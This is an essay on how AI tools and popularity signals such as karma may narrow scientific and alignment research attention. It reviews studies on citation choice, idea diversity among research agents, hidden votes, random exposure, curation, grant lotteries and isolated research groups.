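The main evidence on the other side comes from what researchers did after they started using AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 246 million visits to arXiv papers. After Microsoft added AI chat to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, visitors from Bing opened books 26% more often and read slightly newer and less-cited work than visitors from Google did.

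Kusumegi and colleagues also compared authors' citations before and after their abstracts began to show signs of AI writing, using similar authors without these signs as a control group. After the change, the works they cited were about four months newer on average and had about 2% lower citation impact. These effects are small, but they go against the idea that AI leads everyone to cite older, well-known work.

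Liu and colleagues tested what models cite when nobody checks their choices, while Kusumegi and colleagues observed people who could search further, reject suggestions and add papers they already knew. An author whose abstract sounds AI-written may have used AI only for writing. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before research agents and more capable search tools became common, and they say they can't establish cause and effect.

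Human reference lists are an imperfect standard. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, an AI judge rated only 51% of human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88% of the papers chosen by the best automated ranking systems. The judge may share those systems' preferences, as the models in the citation experiment shared one another's. But people also cite papers out of habit or to credit a piece of software, and a model that skipped such citations wouldn't necessarily be a worse guide to the literature.

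### Narrower topics and safer ideas

AI could narrow research by making some topics easier to study, even when it doesn't choose any papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. It mapped the papers so that similar ones lay close together, then measured how widely random batches spread. The AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on similar things without building on each other's results.

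Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had good reason to keep using it even if the field became narrower. Hao and colleagues link the narrowing mainly to the availability of data, because AI is most useful where data are plentiful. This resembles Wentworth's streetlight effect more than herding. The study leaves out computer science and mostly covers older AI methods, so it provides little evidence about language models as readers.

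*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though the results depend heavily on how researchers use AI. The two findings are compatible because individual papers can combine ideas in new ways even if, as a group, they cluster around fewer topics.

Research agents also seem to stay close to what they have read. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave agents five related papers at a time and asked for new ideas, collecting 219,655 ideas across 12 fields. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between ideas on the same topic. The agents' ideas scored 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers, and were less varied in every field except mathematics.

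Only 10.5% of the agents' ideas included a research question that was missing from the five starting papers, but 90.4% included a new method. New questions were rare even though the instructions called for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Four of the five models were fairly small, so stronger ones might do better, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas.

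The agents' ideas were also closer to the starting papers than later human papers citing those starting papers were. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people often cite a paper in passing while writing about something else.

### Alignment papers

Nobody seems to have measured which alignment papers AI systems choose to read or cite. The closest evidence is about which ideas AI agents pursue when they do alignment research.

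In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. When each agent chose its own direction, most of them soon converged on a few methods, such as having the model learn from its own answers. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the agents kept trying a wider range of ideas, improved faster and got better final results. The agents could read one another's findings on a shared forum, so the experiment doesn't show whether they converged because they copied one another or because they were all the same model.

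A later experiment by the same group, reported in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, found no such benefit. Teams of five agents tried to fix problems such as deception and flattery in small models. They shared a forum and a ranking of the best methods, yet the variety of their ideas fell only slightly over time. Starting the agents with different ideas from human researchers didn't improve their results. These agents used a newer version of Claude and worked on different problems, and either change could explain the different result.

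Each of those teams also began with a literature survey that four other AI agents had written. All five researchers read it, though they could search the web for more. The agents that wrote the survey and the agents that read it were the same model. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a different survey would have led the agents to different methods.

A direct test on alignment papers would be fairly easy. Researchers could give several companies' models the titles and summaries of the 800 or so works in Arb Research's review and ask which they would read. The models would see no scores in some runs and randomly assigned karma in others. Agreement between models in the runs without scores would show shared preferences, and any extra interest in high-karma works in the other runs would show sensitivity to popularity. Researchers could also name the authors' employers in some runs to see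 whether a company's model favours that company's research.

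## Would hidden votes, random exposure or curation spread attention better?

Popularity can affect what readers think, what they see and who gets paid, and fixing one of these may do little about the others. Hiding scores, for example, doesn't stop popular posts from getting the best places on the page.

### Hiding scores and names

A forum could hide each post's score for a day, or until the post reaches 20 points. Readers would lose little information, because an early score comes from a handful of voters. Early scores are also the most likely to lead later voters to copy earlier ones. Starting every post at 1 point, whoever wrote it, would remove another early advantage.

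Scores do save readers time, though. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, paid people 12 cents each to pick out important stories from a list of 100 science news items. People who could see earlier votes finished about 40 seconds (20%) sooner. The final vote totals still matched the stories' appeal about as well as when votes were hidden. Appeal here means the estimated chance that someone who saw a story's title and summary would vote for it.

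Part of the saving came from reading less. Among people who opened any full stories, the average fell from 4.3 stories to 2.5 when votes were visible. Reading less does little harm if the aim is to find appealing headlines, but people find the mistakes in a research paper by reading it. Visible votes also made the totals more unequal, although a story's position and content each mattered about twice as much.

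In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, people who opened a story voted for it 66% of the time if they could see earlier votes and 50% of the time if they couldn't, so seeing the votes seems to have changed their opinions of stories as well as which ones they opened. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) found no such effect among 1,621 unpaid volunteers, who each opened a science story and then decided whether to recommend it. The tasks may explain the difference, because Hogg and Lerman's website urged anyone who tried to finish with fewer than five votes or clicks to recommend more stories, and copying the crowd was a quick way to do that.

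Readers can also hide scores for themselves. Around 2009, a LessWrong member called Marcello posted an "anti-kibitzer", a tool that hides vote counts and commenters' names so that readers can judge a comment before seeing either. But if the site still sorts comments by score, readers can guess that the top one is popular.

Hiding authors' names is harder to justify than hiding scores. An author's record is evidence about a post, especially when the post would take weeks to check, and readers in a small field will often recognise the author anyway. But reputation can also mislead readers most when work is hard to judge, as the research on Howard Hughes appointments suggested. A forum could compromise by showing the author's name only after a reader has voted.

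Hiding scores also prevents readers from noticing and correcting unfair ones. In Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, some readers seem to have upvoted comments to correct unfair downvotes.

### Giving unread posts a chance

Readers can't vote for posts they never see, so a forum faces what computer scientists call the explore-exploit trade-off, the choice between options known to be good and options nobody has tested. A forum exploits when it shows posts that earlier readers liked, and explores when it uses some of the page for posts that hardly anyone has judged.

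If a front page has ten slots and each ranked post is worth 5 units to a reader, the page is worth 50 units. If two of the slots are instead filled at random from 40 unread posts, worth 2 units each on average, the page is worth 8 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 44 units, or 12% less per visit. Each unread post then has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing.

The forum gets information in return. Suppose two of the 40 posts are excellent and worth 8 each. Once the forum has found them, it can give them two of the ranked slots and gain 2 × (8 − 5) = 6 units per visit, exactly what each visit cost during the search. The search therefore pays for itself if the excellent posts stay on the page for at least as many visits as it took to find them. In general, exploring is worthwhile when

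later visits × gain per later visit > search visits × loss per search visit.

How long the search takes depends on how clearly votes separate the posts. Suppose 16% of people who see an excellent post upvote it, compared with 4% for the other 38 posts.

| Times each post appears | Visits needed | Votes needed to pass | Chance that an excellent post passes | Ordinary posts that pass by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
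| 20 | 400 | 3 | 64% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 10 | 97% | 0.3 |

The longer search makes few mistakes, but the forum needs about another 2,000 visits to make up for what it lost by searching. If none of the 40 posts is better than the ranked ones, it never makes up the loss. Posts on LessWrong sink within days, so a forum would need either heavy traffic or a way to bring good posts back later.

*Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) tested random exposure on a website of jokes and quotations. The researchers randomly split 962 volunteers into two groups, each with its own list of 1,000 items ranked by "funny" votes. For one group, the site inserted the items that nobody in the group had viewed, in random order, from position 21 down. Items expired after at most 30 days, and the researchers replaced each with another of equal quality. In the last 15 days of the 45-day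 test, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% larger in this group than in the group with the ordinary ranking.

This is striking because few people look that far down a list. Based on how visits fell with position on this site, position 21 would get only about 1% as many as the top. But the researchers ran only one group of each kind, and Music Lab showed that two groups can differ a lot by luck. The result also may not carry over to research papers, since people can judge a joke in seconds but need longer to judge a paper.

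For search engines, Pandey and colleagues recommend filling about one in ten result places at random with pages that nobody has seen, starting from the first or second place. In their simulations, this helped most when pages lasted a long time, because fewer new pages then competed for the random places. It didn't help when the average page already had 1,000 visits a day, because people found the good pages anyway. Alignment posts have few readers, which favours random exposure, but they spend little time on the front page, which counts against it. LessWrong's age quotas reserve space for older posts, though software still chooses among them by predicted clicks.

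Random order would matter for research papers too. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) studied ten million paper recommendations, randomly shuffling some of the lists, and found that clicks depended on a paper's place in the list.

### Evidence from large platforms

Video and image platforms have enough users to test whether early losses lead to later gains. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues at Google reserved slots on a short-video platform for new and little-seen videos. An ordinary experiment would have missed part of the effect, because a video that becomes popular in one group of users soon reaches the other. The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users, and each group saw only its own share.

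A video stopped getting reserved slots once it had enough positive responses. Over the next three months, about 50% more videos reached large audiences in the group with reserved slots. The increase was about the same whether "large" meant 10,000 positive responses or 10 million, so the slots didn't only help mediocre videos become modestly successful.

*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports only a minor short-term loss of engagement in a one-month test of a similar slot. Creators with access to the slot uploaded more, and the increase grew during the month. If forum authors reacted the same way, random exposure could help readers find good posts and also lead authors to write more of them, though it might attract more bad posts too.

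In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) withheld new content from some Pinterest users for a long period. To make the comparison fair, they removed an equal amount of content at random for everyone else. Users who saw new content were more likely to keep coming back, and this outweighed the short-term downside of showing it. The number of successful content providers also rose by 99% in a year, but that is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

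Pinterest's first method for choosing among new items, Thompson sampling, favours those whose appeal is uncertain. Suppose 2 of 10 readers upvoted one post and 200 of 1,000 upvoted another. Both have a 20% approval rate, but the first post's true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 52%, and the second's only from 18% to 23%. The system draws a random value for each post, mostly from within these ranges, and shows the post with the higher value. The little-read post will often win until more votes narrow its range. Pinterest also stops testing an item once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is low. A forum that copied both rules would waste fewer slots than one that picked unread posts at random.

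All these platforms measure success by how much people use them. A researcher could enjoy a feed and return to it every day without finding anything that improves their work.

### Ranking by estimated quality

A forum could also rank posts by the share of readers who liked them. Abeliuk and colleagues tested this with ten science stories. They randomly assigned volunteers to one of four page designs and ran four separate copies of each, with about 100 people per copy. They estimated a story's quality by dividing its recommendations by the number of times people opened it.

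| Order of the stories | Earlier recommendations | Top story's average share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | shown | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest estimated quality first | shown | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest estimated quality first | hidden | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | hidden | 19% | 0.35 |

Sorting by popularity produced a different winner in each of the four copies, and two of the winners had low estimated quality. Sorting by estimated quality, with recommendations still visible, produced only two winners, and they were about equally good. But unlike any forum, the researchers could estimate quality from all 16 copies together, so a lucky start in one copy hardly affected the estimate. They accept that they had too few copies to show that sorting by estimated quality removes luck entirely.

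A better ranking won't necessarily spread attention. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2015), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, proved that ranking items by quality while showing their popularity eventually gives the best item the entire market, however small its lead in quality. Their model assumes that whoever ranks the items knows their quality beforehand. Nobody knows which alignment agenda will work, and a ranking that sent everyone to the current favourite would remove the variety needed to discover that the favourite was wrong.

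### Choosing by hand

Curators can read a post before deciding whether others should see it, but this takes time. Reading every LessWrong post from 2024 for ten minutes each would take about 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work. Curators therefore tend to find posts on the front page, where other readers have already narrowed the choice. A forum could instead give each curator a random sample of little-read posts, and reading fifty a month would take about eight hours.

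With a single curator, one person's taste replaces the crowd's. Adding curators helps only if the forum combines their opinions in a way that preserves their differences. Two people who reviewed Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* a year later gave it scores of −4 and +4. The reviewer who gave it −4 thought the post mostly complained that other researchers didn't share Wentworth's taste. The other found several parts insightful, including the account of why people turn away from hard problems. Their scores add up to 0, the same total as for a post neither had an opinion about.

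Averages have the same problem. Suppose three curators score one post 9, 2 and 2 out of ten and another post 5, 5 and 5. A committee that goes by averages will choose the second post. If each curator instead picks one post a week under their own name, the curator who gave the first post a 9 will pick it, and readers can learn whose picks suit them. A curator could still use the position to promote friends or a pet theory. Choosing curators by how much they post would also favour people who are already prominent, much as asking prolific authors to do more peer review might.

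Prizes and retrospective reviews do little for posts that hardly anyone opened, because someone has to nominate a post first. A prize limited to posts with less than 30 karma might help if the judges had to search for candidates themselves. I wouldn't expect a large effect on attention, since becoming a Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigator did little to increase citations of most papers the scientist had already published.

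### Lotteries and reserved grants

Since 2022, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has tested a partial lottery for grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the Academy then draws the winners at random from those that pass.

A lottery among proposals that pass a quality check makes sense if reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking good ones, as they seem to be at NeurIPS. When good proposals have similar scores, a slight preference for fashionable topics can decide which ones get funded. Suppose 60 equally good proposals pass the check, 40 of them on a fashionable agenda, and the funder can afford 20. If reviewers add half a standard deviation to the fashionable proposals' scores, funding the top 20 would give about 16 grants to the fashionable agenda and 4 to the rest, while a lottery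 would average about 13 and 7.

A lottery would still give the fashionable agenda two thirds of the grants, because two thirds of the proposals were for that agenda. A lottery also makes no use of whatever reviewers know about which good proposals are best.

According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and about 60% pass the quality check. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards and reported a success rate of 19%. If the pass rate hadn't changed, applicants who passed had roughly a one in three chance of an award. More applications mean more hours spent on proposals that win nothing. The Fellows also have to check every application, although the Academy had hoped to reduce their workload.

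Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that more scholars from ethnic minorities have applied for and won grants, and that rejected applicants find the result easier to accept. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed. They also don't show whether the lottery funded more unusual research.

A lottery does let a funder measure what its grants achieve, because winners and losers differ only by chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using one in 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used it to compare winners and losers among 88 researchers over an average of nearly four years. Even if half of them had won, a study of that size could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

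A funder that wants more variety than its applicants offer has to set money aside for it. It could reserve a fifth of its grants for agendas with fewer than ten full-time researchers, while keeping the same quality check. It should measure an agenda's size by its staff rather than its papers, since a few researchers can publish a lot.

Applicants for reserved grants will be tempted to relabel popular work as something rarer, and some agendas have few researchers because they are bad. Limiting the grants to two years, with renewal only after an outside review, would make it harder for bad agendas to keep their funding.

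### Keeping groups apart

Researchers can also preserve variety by hearing less from one another. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 and 2010 with models of scientists who test competing methods, share results with the colleagues they are connected to, and use whichever method looks better. In these models, scientists learn faster when they are all connected, but they may also all drop the better method after a run of unlucky results, and they won't discover the mistake unless someone tests it again.

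A simple example shows the rough size of the effect. Everyone knows that an old method works half the time, but nobody knows yet that a new one works 55% of the time. Groups of researchers run 100 trials of the new method in total, and each group drops the method if fewer than half of its own trials succeed.

| Number of groups | Trials per group | Chance that a given group drops the better method | Chance that every group drops it |
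|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 50 | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 25 | 31% | 1% |

With more groups, someone is more likely to keep the better method, but any particular group is also more likely to be wrong for the time being.

The benefit nearly disappears when the question is easier. If the new method worked 65% of the time, even a single connected group would drop it only about once in a thousand cases. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found a similar limit in Zollman's models. Less communication helped only when learning was difficult, such as when the methods were nearly equal or the scientists had little data.

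Pressure to agree with others is a separate factor from how much scientists hear from them. When *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds this pressure to models of this kind, the scientists usually become less likely to choose the successful action.

Some evidence from real groups is consistent with Zollman's models. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a field experiment in which 733 programmers competed to develop an algorithm. Those who shared unfinished code quickly converged on the most successful recent approaches, while those who worked without communicating tried a much wider range. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) found that biomedical claims about how drugs affect genes were much less likely to replicate if they came from centralised communities, whose experiments weren't independent. This is weaker evidence than the experiment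 because these communities may differ from others in ways besides centralisation.

Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, argues that scientists can crowd into the same fields even if they share all their information and don't copy each other. In a simplified version, a researcher can do a safe project worth 1 in an existing field or start a new field that has a one in four chance of being worth 3 and is otherwise worth nothing. The new field is worth 0.75 on average, so she chooses the safe project.

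If she started the new field and it succeeded, everyone after her could do projects worth 3. If it failed, they could return to safe projects worth 1. Later researchers' projects would be worth 1.5 on average instead of 1. But she would bear the expected loss of 0.25 herself, so each researcher waits for someone else to go first.

Someone may start a new field simply because they haven't heard of the existing one, which would be the safer option. Mandler's example is particle physics in the late 1960s, when much of the field had abandoned quantum field theory for a fashionable alternative called the bootstrap model. Physicists in the Soviet Union, far from the centre of bootstrap research on the American west coast, kept studying gauge fields, which later became central to the standard model. However, isolated groups that wasted their time are less likely to appear in such histories.

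Mandler's argument conflicts with one remedy for information cascades, which is for researchers to share more of their evidence. Sharing should help if researchers crowd together because they can't see one another's evidence, but not if they all have the same evidence and prefer the safest project. In that case, grants for new fields would do more good.

*Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) offers a compromise in which tightly connected groups have only weak links to one another, so news spreads quickly within each group but only occasionally between them. In the paper's model, this arrangement earns much higher payoffs than strong links everywhere.

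In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth proposes a group similar to these. He wants physicists to move into alignment and form a mostly separate community with its own venues, and sees ILIAD, a theory conference, as a small start. But Zollman argues for separation because nobody knows which group is right, while Wentworth thinks the existing field rewards the wrong work and would draw newcomers away from the hard problems.

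The models also assume that each group can run trials and learn from the results. Alignment theorists often have no decisive trial to run, so a separate community of them could stay wrong for a long time, with fewer critics to point it out. A weak link to the rest of the field, such as a yearly review of each other's best work, would reduce this risk.

### What a forum, a funder and a reader could try

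A forum could test hidden scores and extra exposure in the same experiment. It would hide the scores of a random half of new posts for 48 hours, and show each post in a separately chosen random half to readers at least 200 times. At LessWrong's 2024 posting rate, about 200 posts a month would get the extra exposure. With two random slots on the front page, that would take about 20,000 visits a month.

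This would separate the effect of copying other people's votes from the effect of visibility. The forum should record how many people open each post, what share of them upvote it and how long they spend reading. A year later, it should count follow-up work and compare review scores. More equal karma wouldn't by itself be a success, because the extra appearances could have gone to bad posts.

A funder could draw lots among proposals that pass its quality check and reserve some grants for small agendas. Two years later, it should check which winners and losers are still working on the topic and whether anyone outside their group has used the results. It should also ask applicants for reserved grants what they would do without the money, because a grant adds no variety if they would have done the same work anyway.

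A reader could try this without anyone's permission by picking a little-read post at random each week, hiding the author and score, and writing down a rating before looking at either. If one such post in 20 is excellent, as in the front-page example, they have more than a 90% chance of finding at least one within a year. They should also note whether any of the posts changed what they worked on. If none did, a few hours of reading will still have given them a little evidence that karma was already showing them what they needed.
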